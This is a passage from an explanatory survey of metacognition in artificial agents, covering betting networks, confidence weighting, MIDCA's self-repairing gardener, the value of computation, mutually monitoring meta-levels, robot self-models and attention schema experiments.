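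Comparing the two versions with a cascade shows what the betting network adds to the cascade. The published averages and spreads show a clear gain in Seaquest and Harvest Partnership, a less certain one in Asterix, and no significant change in the other six environments. In Seaquest, where the player must watch an oxygen supply while avoiding enemies and rescuing divers, only agents with both a betting network and a cascade learned much.

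Vargas Mazuera suggests that the combination helps most in complex games such as Seaquest. The trend is the opposite in Melting Pot, where MAPS beat the plain agent in the two harvest worlds but not in the two more socially complex ones. An earlier version of the work, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), reports strong performance in Territory Inside Out, but in the thesis MAPS scores below the plain agent there.

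The thesis also ranks MAPS above the actor-critic agent in most environments because MAPS has higher t-scores against the plain agent. But a t-score falls when results vary more between runs, so a worse agent can get a higher t-score if its results vary less. In Space Invaders, the actor-critic agent earned more than twice as much as MAPS and still had the lower t-score.

It is also unclear why the combination works when it does. Taken literally, the equations for the Atari agents set each unit to its full value at the first step of the cascade. Every later step averages that value with itself, so the later steps change nothing unless something random, such as dropout, intervenes. The betting network may help only because any additional training task can help a network learn useful features of a game. To show that an agent benefits from judging its own performance, the experiment would need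 a control agent with an unrelated extra task of the same size.

Vargas Mazuera also tested whether MAPS could reduce forgetting when an agent learns one game after another. Some agents had a betting network and a second network that preserved the old game's weights. After one new game, these agents kept 45 per cent of their earlier performance on average, and 84 per cent at best. After two or more new games, they had lost most of it.

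### Confidence as a common currency

A confidence estimate is more directly useful when several components have to pool their answers. Suppose the hospital robot's planner predicts that a trip will take 10 minutes, and a program that monitors the corridors predicts 14. Both predictions are unbiased and their errors are independent, but the error variance is 1 for the planner and 4 for the corridor program.

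A plain average gives 12 minutes. Its variance is (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, so the robot would do better to ignore the corridor program and use the planner's estimate alone. The best weights are proportional to the inverse of each variance, here 1 and 0.25, or 0.8 and 0.2 once they add up to 1. The combined estimate is then

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8 minutes,

and its variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. This is better than either estimate alone.

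Cleeremans and colleagues cite a similar argument about the human mind by Shea and the psychologist Chris Frith. *Global workspace theory* holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Shea and Frith argue that such a workspace can't function well unless the representations in it come with estimates of confidence. Vision, memory and hearing represent different things in different ways, but each can indicate how reliable its contribution is. The systems can then compare their contributions on a common scale of confidence, without information about how the others work.

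The common measure has to mean the same thing in every component. If the corridor program reports a variance of 0.25 when the true figure is 4, its weight rises to 0.8. The combined estimate becomes 13.2 minutes with a true variance of 2.6, which is worse than the plain average. The summing agents had the same weakness, since a component with inflated values could dominate the total.

Fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, like a fixed ten-minute margin, would be enough if the components' reliability never changed. But if the two variances swap on half of all trips, the best fixed weights are equal and give a variance of 1.25 on every trip, whereas a robot that knows which component is currently more reliable still achieves 0.8. Even then, the robot doesn't need to know why a component expects 14 minutes.

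### Whether judging oneself requires a theory of mind

Proust argues that metacognition is distinct from metarepresentation because the two differ in structure. To find out whether she can recall a name, a student starts trying to recall it, and her sense of how the attempt is going guides whether she continues. The evaluation is part of the activity it evaluates. By contrast, she can think "Peter remembers the name" without trying to remember anything.

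Metarepresentations can also be embedded in one another without limit and used as premises in all kinds of reasoning. A feeling of knowing has neither property. Proust accepts that people can redescribe such a feeling as a thought about their own memory, but she holds that the feeling functions without that thought.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own thoughts by applying their theory of mind to themselves. They interpret their own behaviour, circumstances and inner speech much as they would interpret someone else's. His evidence includes cases in which people confidently give false explanations of what they did. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings and then said they had chosen it for its quality. An observer who didn't know about the effect of position might have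 guessed the same.

The betting networks fit Proust's description in most respects. They place informative bets without any concept of belief or error, they can't judge their own bets without a third network, and a bet can't serve as a premise in further reasoning. Like any confidence score, a bet is a metarepresentation only in the broad sense. But the 2010 networks lack one important part of Proust's description, because their bets don't guide the activity they evaluate.

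The comparator also has something in common with Carruthers's account, because it uses only the task network's input and output, which an outside observer could also see. If an engineer connected it to a different network with the same layout, it could judge that network in the same way. The betting network for the Iowa task has more privileged access, because it reads hidden units that such an observer could not see. Yet Pasquali and colleagues consider the comparator the better model of knowing that one knows, because it represents accuracy separately from the processing that produces the answer.

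Carruthers can accept that these networks bet well without a theory of mind. He attributes apparent metacognition in animals, such as declining a difficult test, to beliefs and desires of varying strength, and he could treat a bet as a similar response to uncertainty. The networks therefore challenge his view only if placing an informative bet counts as metacognition. They don't show how people come to have thoughts such as "I am probably wrong about this".

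Evidence from children can be read in the same two ways. Vargas Mazuera cites work by Louise Goupil and colleagues in which infants asked for help when they didn't know an answer, long before the age at which children usually pass standard false-belief tests. Proust's account predicts this order, but Carruthers could reply that the infants were responding to uncertainty without representing it. Vargas Mazuera also cites a finding that children with better early monitoring skills later have a better theory of mind. Monitoring may provide the experiences that children learn to describe as thoughts, or both skills may depend on something else that develops early.

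## MIDCA, an agent that records and repairs its own reasoning

A bet on an answer can show that the answer is probably wrong, but not which step of the reasoning failed or how to fix it. An agent can learn more by recording its reasoning and examining the record when something fails, as the *metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture* (MIDCA) does. In *Computational Metacognition*, Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstration of MIDCA's complete metacognitive cycle, using a simulated gardener that accidentally kills the plants it is supposed to protect.

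### Two cycles

MIDCA's object level works in six phases. *Perceive* identifies the objects around the agent and the relations between them. *Interpret* compares the result with what the agent expected, tries to explain any discrepancy, and adds new goals to an agenda. *Evaluate* checks whether the agent has achieved its current goals. *Intend* selects the next goals from the agenda, *Plan* finds a sequence of actions to achieve them, and *Act* carries out the actions one at a time.

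The meta-level has a matching cycle, but its input is a trace of the object level's processing. The trace alternates between *mental states* and *mental actions*. A mental state lists the current goals, the agenda, the current plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies, any explanations, and the last action in the world. A mental action is either one of the object level's phases or a smaller step within the Interpret phase, such as explaining a discrepancy. After every object-level phase, the meta-level runs its whole cycle while the object level waits.

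To find faults in a trace, the meta-level needs expectations about reasoning as well as about the world. MIDCA stores each one as a triple of a mental state, a mental action and the mental state that should follow. For example, if the agent has a goal before Plan runs, it should have a plan afterwards. If it has none, its reasoning has gone wrong, even if the world is as expected.

### A dead plant and a missing explanation

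In Cox and colleagues' simplest example, a native plant grows in cell (3,3) of a grid, and invasive plants grow in (3,2) and (2,5). The agent must remove the invasive plants and preserve the native one. In its model of spraying, herbicide kills only the plant in the target cell, but in this garden it also kills plants in all adjacent cells. The agent sprays (3,2), and the native plant dies. The trace then develops as follows.

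| Mental action | What the trace contains afterwards |
|---|---|
| Plan | A plan to spray (3,2) and then (2,5) |
| Act | The last action, spraying (3,2) |
| Perceive | A model of the world with no native plant in (3,3) |
| Detect discrepancies | A mismatch between that model and the expected garden |
| Explain | No explanation |

The dead plant violates an expectation about the world. The empty last row violates an expectation about reasoning:

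(discrepancy ∈ sᵢ, Explain, explanation ∈ sᵢ₊₁).

Here sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ are the mental states before and after the attempt to explain. If the agent had seen another gardener spraying nearby, it could have explained the death and adopted the goal of stopping that gardener. Its reasoning would not have failed, so the meta-level would have had nothing to repair.

The meta-level now has to explain why there was no explanation. It searches a library of patterns that link reasoning failures to their causes. The pattern that fits this case has three conditions: the agent sprayed, no other agent was nearby, and the agent's knowledge of spraying is incomplete. MIDCA negates the last condition to form a goal, which is to learn a better model of spraying.

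A planning program then makes a one-step plan to reach this goal, which is to run FOIL, a learning program that derives general rules from examples. If the dead plant stood directly north of the sprayed cell, FOIL concludes that spraying a cell has the same effect on the cell to its north. MIDCA adds this effect to its model of spraying and returns to the object level. It learns about the other directions from later failures.

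MIDCA reaches its diagnosis by matching a pattern. If the native plant had died of disease just after the agent sprayed nearby, the same pattern would seem to fit, and the meta-level would attribute the death to the spray. The diagnosis is therefore a metarepresentation that can be wrong. It also comes closer to the strict sense of metarepresentation than a conflict value or a bet does. Before MIDCA can run the learning step, it has to mark its model of spraying as outdated, which represents that model as no longer fitting the world. But the mark doesn't record how the old model was wrong.

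### What the garden experiment tested

Cox and colleagues compared this agent with a standard planning agent in a garden of 36 cells inside a ten-by-ten grid. They generated 100 random gardens for each number of goals from 1 to 20, for a total of 2,000 trials. The ratio of native to invasive plants was 75:25 in these trials and 60:40 in another 2,000.

In the published graphs, both agents achieved a smaller share of their goals as the number of goals grew, but the learning agent did better throughout. With 20 goals and a ratio of 75:25, the learning agent's median score was well above the standard agent's, and its scores varied little. The gap was narrower at 60:40, which Cox and colleagues attribute to fewer native plants growing beside invasive ones.

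Even a perfect model of spraying can't make every goal achievable. In the simple garden above, the agent would have to spray from outside the garden to remove the invasive plant in (3,2) without killing the native plant, which it can't do. It achieves two of its three goals whether it sprays or not. The repaired model raises the score in other arrangements, such as when an invasive plant has two native neighbours, or when the agent can reach it by spraying an empty cell on its far side.

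The comparison shows that an agent with a repaired model of spraying does better than one with a faulty model. It doesn't show that the agent needed a trace to make the repair, because the standard agent couldn't learn at all and couldn't reject harmful goals. A fairer comparison would use an agent that runs FOIL on its last action whenever a plant dies unexpectedly. This fixed rule needs no self-model, so it seems possible to compare learning with and without metacognition. Cox and colleagues consider such a comparison problematic because they regard deliberate, goal-driven learning as metacognitive in itself. In a garden where only one action has a faulty model, the rule might do just as well as a trace. A trace should help more when the fault could lie in the agent's perception, its goals or any of several action models.

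Such tests are rare across this family of systems. Nolte and colleagues searched 16 databases and identified 36 architectures in 101 relevant reports, though some passages of their review give 35 or 37. About 56 per cent of the architectures store records of their processing as symbols, such as labelled events. Another 22 per cent attach numerical data to the symbols, and only one uses numerical data alone.

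Nolte and colleagues found a quantitative test of the same agent with and without these records for only about 17 per cent of the architectures, and they count MIDCA's garden among these tests. Nobody had compared two of the architectures on this point. In one of the clearer tests, a tutoring program based on the CARINA architecture had to recommend learning resources while some were unavailable. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time with a trace of its memory events and 71 per cent without. The results for ACT-R, a long-established model of human cognition, were mixed. Learning from stored episodes generally made it worse at one problem-solving task, and helped only when the problem was randomised or made smaller.

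Some systems can't run without their records. SCADS, which simulates how young children discover ways of adding, finds new methods by analysing traces of its old ones. Without the traces it would probably stop learning, so comparing its performance with and without them would reveal little about whether a simpler method could replace them. The test domains are also very limited. Nolte and colleagues found only one relevant real-world experiment, with a robot that played games about as difficult as tic-tac-toe.

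### What a trace adds to a single value

A conflict value or a confidence score can change how hard an agent tries. *Before you &lt;think&gt;, monitor* (2025) describes a language-model system that uses a single value this way. Before each attempt, the model rates the problem's difficulty from 0 to 1. If the previous attempt scored badly for coherence or consistency, the rating goes up and the model receives more computation. The paper presents this as a less demanding alternative to storing a full record of each failure, comparable to a person's sense that a task is harder than it looked.

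More planning time would not help the gardener, because a planner with the same model of spraying would still produce plans that kill native plants. The trace helps because it connects the failure to a particular action model that MIDCA can change.

Correcting its model can also give the agent a reason to change its goals. Once the gardener has a correct model of spraying, it can work out that removing a certain invasive plant would kill a native one, and reject that goal. Cox and colleagues describe two further changes that they did not test in the garden. If resources are too scarce for the original goal, the meta-level can substitute an easier one that serves the same purpose. The agent can also delegate a goal to another agent, which requires some theory of mind.

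A trace can also justify reordering goals. Suppose the hospital robot has to deliver medicine to ward 6 and charge its battery, but its planner fails to find a plan. A low confidence score would indicate only that something was wrong. If the trace showed that the planner had rejected every route for lack of charge, the robot would have a reason to charge first. If every route depended on a broken lift, it would have a reason to drop the delivery or ask a porter to make it.

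The robot would need a more detailed trace than MIDCA's, which records the inputs and outputs of each phase but not the plans the planner rejected. Nolte and colleagues describe several ways of choosing the level of detail. Soar can store a snapshot of its working memory after every processing cycle. Metacat, a program that solves letter puzzles by analogy, stores only the few dozen events, out of hundreds, that it rates as important. Its predecessor, Copycat, could propose the same wrong answer over and over. Metacat detects such repetition in its trace and temporarily suppresses the ideas that led to the answer so that it can try others.

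### When further thought is worth the delay

Recording and examining a trace takes time that the agent could spend on its task. MIDCA runs a metacognitive cycle after every phase, whether or not the cycle is likely to be useful, and Cox and colleagues accept that this could waste computation when time is short.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a general rule for such choices in the early 1990s. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they defined the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in a decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for performing it. The agent should choose the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it should stop thinking and take the action that currently looks best.

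Suppose the hospital robot can take route A, which takes 10 minutes, or route B, which is equally likely to take 6 or 16. Route B averages 11 minutes, so without further thought the robot should take A. But it could first analyse the lift records and find out which time applies to B. It would then take B in the good case and A in the bad one, for an average of

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 minutes.

The analysis saves 2 minutes on average. If it takes half a minute, its value is 1.5 minutes and the robot should do it. If it takes 3 minutes, its value is −1 minute and the robot should set off at once. Suppose instead that route B takes either 12 or 22 minutes. The analysis would remove just as much uncertainty, but the robot would choose A whatever the result, so even a very quick analysis would waste time.

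The phrase "continuing in the best way" makes the rule hard to apply. Suppose route B has two lifts, each with a one-half probability of working. The route takes 4 minutes if both work and 16 otherwise, and checking a lift takes half a minute. If the robot checks one lift and finds that it works, route B averages 10 minutes, the same as route A. A robot that looks only one computation ahead would conclude that the check is worthless. But if the first lift works, the robot can check the second. It will find both working one time in four and save 6 minutes, for an average saving of 1.5 minutes. The checks take 0.75 minutes on average, because the robot needs the second one only half the time, which leaves a net saving of 0.75 minutes.

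An exact calculation has to consider every such sequence, which is usually impossible. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes several approximations, including one that looks only one computation ahead. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) cites a proof that choosing computations optimally is harder than reasoning optimally about the original problem. It concludes that, with a good reasoner, perfect control of thinking would probably do worse than no control, because it would reach the same solution using more computation. It also concludes that a moderate amount of control can do better than either.

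Some of the architectures in Nolte and colleagues' review already save computation in a similar way. PRODIGY, a planning system from around 1990, uses traces of past problems to develop rules that guide its search. It keeps a rule only if the rule should save more search time than it takes to keep checking whether the rule applies. Some versions of MIDCA detect anomalies with a statistical process that needs little computation, and start the more demanding analysis of the trace only when that process finds one.

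### A language-model agent with a separate controller

In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested a meta-level in agents built from large language models. In their system, *workers* do the task, such as drafting a proof or writing code, and a *controller* decides what work to assign. The system stores everything the workers produce, and the controller retrieves earlier work when it needs it. The controller also keeps a short written summary of progress, for example that a proof looks sound but one step is still unverified.

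Each control cycle has four stages. The controller updates its summary, proposes possible next steps, judges which is worth the resources it would use, and sends instructions to the workers along with selected earlier work. It doesn't see the remaining budget while proposing steps, so that it won't rule out resource-intensive ideas too early. The language model judges what each step is worth rather than calculating the value of computation.

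The comparison agent used the same workers and could also delegate, take notes and stop. But it had no separate controller and made each of these decisions in a single step from its full history. Both agents had the same number of model calls, including the controller's. Dahal and colleagues tested three language models on four sets of problems, and the agent with a separate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons. The average gain on each set was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to reconstruct software, agents using GPT-5.5 passed 71.5 per cent of the tests with the separate controller and 63.7 per cent without it.

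This comparison is better matched than the one in the garden, but it tests a way of organising control rather than control itself. The two agents differed in their stages, their use of memory and the length of the history they worked from, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Equal numbers of calls also don't mean equal computation, since some calls are longer than others. The gains continued as the budget grew, while the comparison agent's performance levelled off. With small budgets, the controller's overhead could make the results worse, as we would expect if its deliberation used more of the budget than it saved.

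*Think²* (2026) reports a similar trade-off within a single model. Prompts that made the model plan, monitor and evaluate its reasoning tripled the rate of successful self-correction, but using this structure for every problem could burden models not specially trained to reason.

Dahal and colleagues' controller can have a worker check or redo a piece of work, but unlike MIDCA's meta-level, it doesn't repair a faulty belief that led the worker astray. The system records which earlier outputs each worker received, and the researchers used this record to distinguish runs that never produced a correct answer from runs that produced one and then submitted something else. In most settings, runs with the separate controller contained a correct answer more often, but the controller's improvement in choosing the final answer was uneven. The controller can therefore discard a correct solution, and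 no further process checks its decision.

### What monitors the meta-level

A second meta-level can check the first, but it can also fail. More than half of the architectures in Nolte and colleagues' review have a single, unmonitored meta-level. The SALS architecture has five layers, each monitoring the one below, so nothing monitors the top layer. Nearly a fifth of the reviewed architectures have no separate meta-level and use the same processes to reason about the world and about their own reasoning. This removes the need for another level, but a fault in those processes could also affect the agent's ability to detect it.

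In *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, Catriona Kennedy and Aaron Sloman describe components that observe and protect one another, including the components that do the monitoring. Nelson and Narens's scheme excludes such a symmetrical relation. In *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, Kennedy (2008) resolves this conflict by treating the meta-level as a role, so that a component can monitor another and be monitored by it at the same time.

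The experimenters tested the idea in a simulated world called Treasure, where a vehicle has to collect treasure, avoid ditches and recharge its energy supply. The treasure gradually loses value, and the system "dies" if the total falls below a minimum. They deliberately damaged parts of the software, including the parts that detect and repair faults.

The agent consists of rules that fire when their conditions hold, and its trace records which rules have fired. Its two meta-levels learn in three stages what normal traces look like. First, they observe the object level in a safe environment. Next, the experimenters introduce faults into the object level only, and the meta-levels take turns, one repairing the faults while the other observes. Each therefore builds a model of how the other behaves when it is working properly. In the final stage, any component can fail, and each meta-level can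 repair the other.

A meta-level concludes that a component has failed if its rules fire in an unusual pattern and the vehicle's situation unexpectedly gets worse at the same time. It then replaces the component with a trusted backup. Kennedy reports that this worked, and that meta-levels could detect and repair faults in each other. This was a proof of concept in a small artificial world, and she gives no success rates to compare it with a single meta-level.

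Nolte and colleagues explain that when there are only two meta-levels, one that is behaving abnormally can't observe the other's attempts to repair it, so nothing checks those repairs. The two can also each report the other as faulty, with no way to determine which is right. Kennedy therefore built a version with three meta-levels, in which each monitors the other two and a majority vote decides whether a repair goes ahead. Voting protects the agent against one faulty meta-level, but not against two that make the same mistake or fall to the same attack. Training was also more complicated, because the meta-levels had to learn what normal voting looks like.

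Adding meta-levels does not remove other weaknesses. The models of normal behaviour are only as good as the training, which has to take place where attackers can't interfere. A backup can restore a damaged rule, but it can't correct a rule that was wrong from the start, such as MIDCA's model of spraying. Kennedy argues that to correct such a rule, the meta-levels would have to explain failures as well as detect them. They would also need different models or methods, because a meta-level that used the same knowledge as its partner would have no basis for identifying errors in that knowledge. She extends the design on paper to cover such explanations, but the Treasure agent does not produce them.

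Kennedy accepts that coverage will have some gaps in practice. According to Nolte and colleagues, she held in earlier work that the monitoring process should be unchangeable, so that not even the object level could influence the traces it produces. The meta-levels can check each other's conclusions, but they all depend on this fixed process to record the traces correctly.

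## A robot that models its body and an agent that models its attention

To detect a broken leg, a robot has to infer the state of its body from its movements, because a trace of its reasoning would not reveal the damage. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported on a robot that could do this and then find a new way to walk. Later experiments gave software agents a simplified model of where they were directing their attention. Both kinds of self-model can improve control, but a leg doesn't represent anything, so a model of it is not a metarepresentation. A model of attention comes closer, because attention determines which inputs shape what the agent represents.

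### A robot that infers its own shape

The robot had four legs, eight motorised joints, an angle sensor for each joint and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Its software started without a description of how the parts fitted together. The possibilities included any flat arrangement of eight limbs, and the software narrowed them down in a loop.

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
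2. A search program generates 15 candidate self-models. Each is a simulated body, which the program adjusts until its tilts are close to the recorded ones.
3. The program looks for a new movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree as much as possible.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program uses the new readings to improve the candidates.

After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a gait that moves it forward. The robot then tries that gait. If its sensor readings are later unexpected, the loop starts again.

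An example with invented figures shows why disagreement among the candidates is useful. Suppose three candidates predict that lifting a front leg will tilt the body by 10, 11 and 12 degrees, and that pushing with a back leg will tilt it by −6, 6 and 18 degrees. Lifting the front leg would do little to separate the candidates, because any result in that range would roughly fit all three. But if the robot pushes with the back leg and tilts by 17 degrees, two of them are clearly wrong.

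Bongard's group compared this method with two others that used the same number of physical movements and about as much computation. One made 16 random movements and then built its models from all the data at once. The other alternated between moving and modelling but chose its movements at random. The group ran each method 30 times with the intact robot and 30 times after the lower part of one leg had broken off.

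| Method | Runs that found the correct arrangement of limbs | Average error, intact robot (cm) | Average error in length of damaged leg (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements, then modelling | 7 of 30 | 9.62 | 5.60 |
| Random movements alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 9.70 | 4.55 |
| Movements chosen by disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.31 | 2.17 |

Choosing movements by disagreement produced more accurate models on average. Individual runs varied a lot, especially after damage, when the errors of the two random methods had standard deviations of about 3 cm, but with 30 runs per method the differences in average error are unlikely to be due to chance. The methods also differed in how often they found the correct arrangement, but 13 successes against 7 or 8 could be due to chance. Recovering from damage was easier than modeling the intact robot, because the software kept the arrangement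 it had already found, changed only the lengths of the limbs, and started every run from the best model of the intact robot.

All three methods built a self-model, so the table doesn't show whether the robot needed one. The walking tests provide some evidence. Bongard's group used the best model to design 30 gaits in simulation. Unlike 30 random sequences of movements, these gaits consistently moved the real robot forward, though not always as far as predicted. Random movement is a weak comparison, because a robot without a self-model could look for a gait by physical trial and error. But Bongard's group point out that this takes hundreds or thousands of physical tests. Their robot needed only 16 to build its model, because it could try out possible bodies and gaits in simulation.

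### Body models since 2006

The 2006 robot's models predicted tilt. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes how researchers have since moved from task-specific models of one quantity to models of the whole body, usable for many tasks. Lipson's group at Columbia University produced a whole-body model that was accurate to about 1 per cent of the robot's workspace, according to Columbia Engineering. The model was a neural network, so the researchers could not see the robot's shape directly in it. When they found a way to display the model, they saw a flickering cloud that surrounded the robot and moved with it.

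Cameras have replaced many of the specialised sensors. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) used a single first-person camera to teach a robot with 12 joints how its own body moved. The robot started with no description of its shape and used the resulting model for basic walking. *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, describes robots that learned to predict their motion by observing themselves. They could then plan movements, detect abnormalities and recover from damage.

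Other groups have obtained similar results. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* describes a robotic hand with no sensors of its own. Its control system uses a single camera to learn how the hand responds to commands. The work appeared in *Nature* in June 2025.

A model can reproduce a robot's appearance without capturing its geometry accurately. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) therefore combines images and joint readings with a few measured positions of the robot's gripping end, from which the system calculates the axis of each joint. On a real six-axis arm, the median error in predicting that end's position was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the standard model. This comparison is more demanding than one with random movement, because engineers could have used the calibrated model instead. The real arm still relied on external markers for feedback when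 it reached for targets.

A learned self-model seems to help more when a robot's body is more complicated. In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared robots that learned a self-model with robots that learned their task directly. The number of independent ways a robot could move accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how much the self-model helped (R² = 0.90).

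Robots can also adapt to damage without modelling it, by searching for a new way of acting that works. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) explains that this often depends on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation it trained in. A robot with a self-model can cope with larger changes and can also use the model to sense its body's position, but learning the model may take a lot of data. The hospital robot might only need to adjust its steering if a wheel were slightly worn, but if a wheel were missing, it could be worth learning a new model of its body.

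### An agent with a movable window of attention

The *attention schema theory*, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and colleagues have developed since 2011, extends this idea from bodies to attention. The brain has a *body schema*, a simplified model of the body's shape and position that helps control movement. According to the theory, the brain also has an *attention schema*, a simplified model of attention that helps control what it attends to. The theory draws on the engineering principle that a good controller needs a model of what it controls, though the theorem behind that principle proves much less.

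Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested the idea with a game. A ball falls through a ten-by-ten grid, one row per step, and the agent has to catch it with a paddle at the bottom. The ball is a black pixel, but visual noise turns each of the other pixels black half the time. The agent can see clearly only through a three-by-three window, which it can move one square per step in any direction. The window starts over the ball. The ball first moves diagonally and then straight down. The agent can't predict when the ball will turn, so it has to keep the window on the ball.

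The agent gains half a point for each step when the window contains the ball and loses half a point for each step when it doesn't. A game lasts ten steps, so the best possible tracking score is 5. A catch earns 2 points, and a miss loses 2.

The attention schema is a second ten-by-ten grid, in which a block of nine black pixels shows the position of the window. It contains no information about the ball. Wilterson and Graziano trained five agents with this grid for 150,000 games each. By the end, they scored about 3.5 for tracking and 0.8 for catching. Under the scoring rules, these scores mean the window contained the ball on about 8.5 steps out of ten and the agents caught it in about 70 per cent of games.

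When Wilterson and Graziano blanked the second grid during test games, both scores dropped sharply. The drop might have shown only that the agents had learned to rely on that input, so the researchers trained other agents with the grid blank from the start. These agents reached a tracking score of only about 0.4, which corresponds to 5.4 steps out of ten.

Wilterson and Graziano also propose that the human attention schema leads people to believe they have subjective experience. Asked whether their own agent is conscious, they answer "yes and no".

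### Whether the schema only supplies missing information

The second grid may have helped only because it contained information the agents otherwise lacked. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the window's position is already visible in the main grid, as a clean patch surrounded by noise. But the clean patch can be hard to identify. It contains at most one black pixel, the ball. A three-by-three patch of noise has 512 equally likely patterns, and ten of them also contain at most one black pixel. Since the window could be in any of 64 positions, the main grid contains, on average, more than one other patch that looks just as clean.

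The agents stored every picture in a game, and the window moved only one square at a time, so they could have resolved much of this ambiguity by comparing successive pictures, but extracting the information this way took work. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or more training might have succeeded without the second grid.

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) examined this alternative more closely. Their agent also has a second grid with a block of nine black pixels. The block starts in the same position as the window, but it then moves as the agent chooses instead of following the window automatically. After the first step, any useful sideways information in the second grid therefore has to come from the agent's choices.

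The table gives the results with the same level of noise as the original game. The best possible scores are 4 for tracking and 2 for catching.

| What happens to the block | Tracking score | Catching score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moves it as it has learned to | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| It always copies the window, in training and testing | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| It moves at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
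| It disappears after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| It is absent throughout training and testing | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent learned to use the block as a rough guide to the window's position, and an exact copy was no better. Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to locate the window. The networks were right 60 per cent of the time using the main grid alone, 61 per cent using the block alone, and 81 per cent using both, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing. Part of the block's accuracy was automatic because the block and the window both moved down one row per step, so even a block that moved sideways at random gave 40 per cent accuracy.

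The block was more useful when the window was harder to find without it. With intermediate noise, the window's position was often unclear from the main grid, and moving the block at random did the most harm. When noise turned every pixel outside the window black, the window was obvious and moving the block at random made little difference. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but it fits the idea that a schema helps by providing information that is hard to get elsewhere.

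That doesn't make the schema redundant. The agent had to maintain a useful record of the window's position in this version of the game, because the experimenters did not keep supplying it. But Piefke and colleagues had also removed the original agent's memory of earlier pictures, so the block was the only way to carry information from one step to the next. The agent may therefore have needed a memory rather than a model of its attention specifically. They acknowledge that a larger network or one with a memory might rely on the schema less.

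A fairer comparison would give the agent a list of its own past moves instead of a second grid. The agent could calculate the window's current position by adding these moves to its starting position. If it learned to do this, it would have built its own model of its attention from ordinary records. If it failed, the experiment would show that the form of the information matters as well as its availability. The existing experiments support the narrower conclusion that an agent controls its attention better when it has usable information about where that attention is.

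### Attention schemas in groups of agents

Attention schema theory also predicts that modeling its own attention helps an agent deal with other agents. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta et al., 2023) tests this in two cooperative games, in which agents avoid ghosts or clean a maze. The agents use a transformer-style attention mechanism, which scores each part of the input to determine how much it influences later processing. In the design that represents the theory, a second network learns to predict the mechanism's output and can switch off individual scores. Unlike Wilterson and Graziano's grid, this schema is learned and can be wrong.

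Liu and colleagues compared the attention schema design with four others. One had no second network, and the other three had one before, after or alongside the attention mechanism. Because three of the rivals also had a second network, the comparison partly controls for the size of the agent. The attention schema design did best, but Liu and colleagues describe its advantage as marginal and their results as preliminary.

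Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the schema that predicted attention but could not control it. It did worse than the standard one, so learning to predict attention was not enough by itself. Another version did well by using the predicted attention directly to choose actions. None of these experiments tested whether the agents represented one another's attention, a question they left to later work.

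Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) studied that question in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, using an adaptation of the same design. They first trained networks to classify pictures, for example as golf balls or garbage trucks, and recorded the networks' attention scores. They then trained other networks, the judges, to distinguish these recordings from scrambled copies. The judges had also trained on pictures, and the researchers froze all but the judges' final layers before the new task. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, where guessing would give 50.

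| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Judged network has a schema | 80.9 | 70.6 |
| Judged network has no schema | 54.6 | 52.8 |

A schema in the judge raised accuracy by 6 percentage points on average, while a schema in the judged network raised it by 22. The schema therefore seemed to make a network easier to read more than it improved the network's ability to read others. Networks with a schema didn't classify pictures any better, either in the original task or after switching to new kinds of picture. Farrell and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit was specific to attention and did not come from the network's added complexity.

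The larger effect may have another explanation. A network with a schema switches off some of its attention scores, and Farrell and colleagues recorded its scores after that step. The networks without a schema had no such step. A pattern with many zeros may be easier to distinguish from its scrambled copy, whether or not the network has learned to predict itself. Separating these effects would require networks that switch scores off without predicting their own attention. The task also measures only whether a judge can recognise a typical pattern of attention, which is much less than working out what another network is attending to.

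In a further experiment, two networks took turns to colour in a picture together. On each turn, neither could tell which pixels the other was about to choose. Their shared reward was

R = 0.5 × (newly coloured pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × pixels chosen by both).

If the two networks coloured 100 new pixels without overlap, they would earn 50, but one overlapping pixel would reduce this to about 18.5. Pairs earned an average of 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. Pairs with two schemas also overlapped about 6 per cent less than pairs with none.

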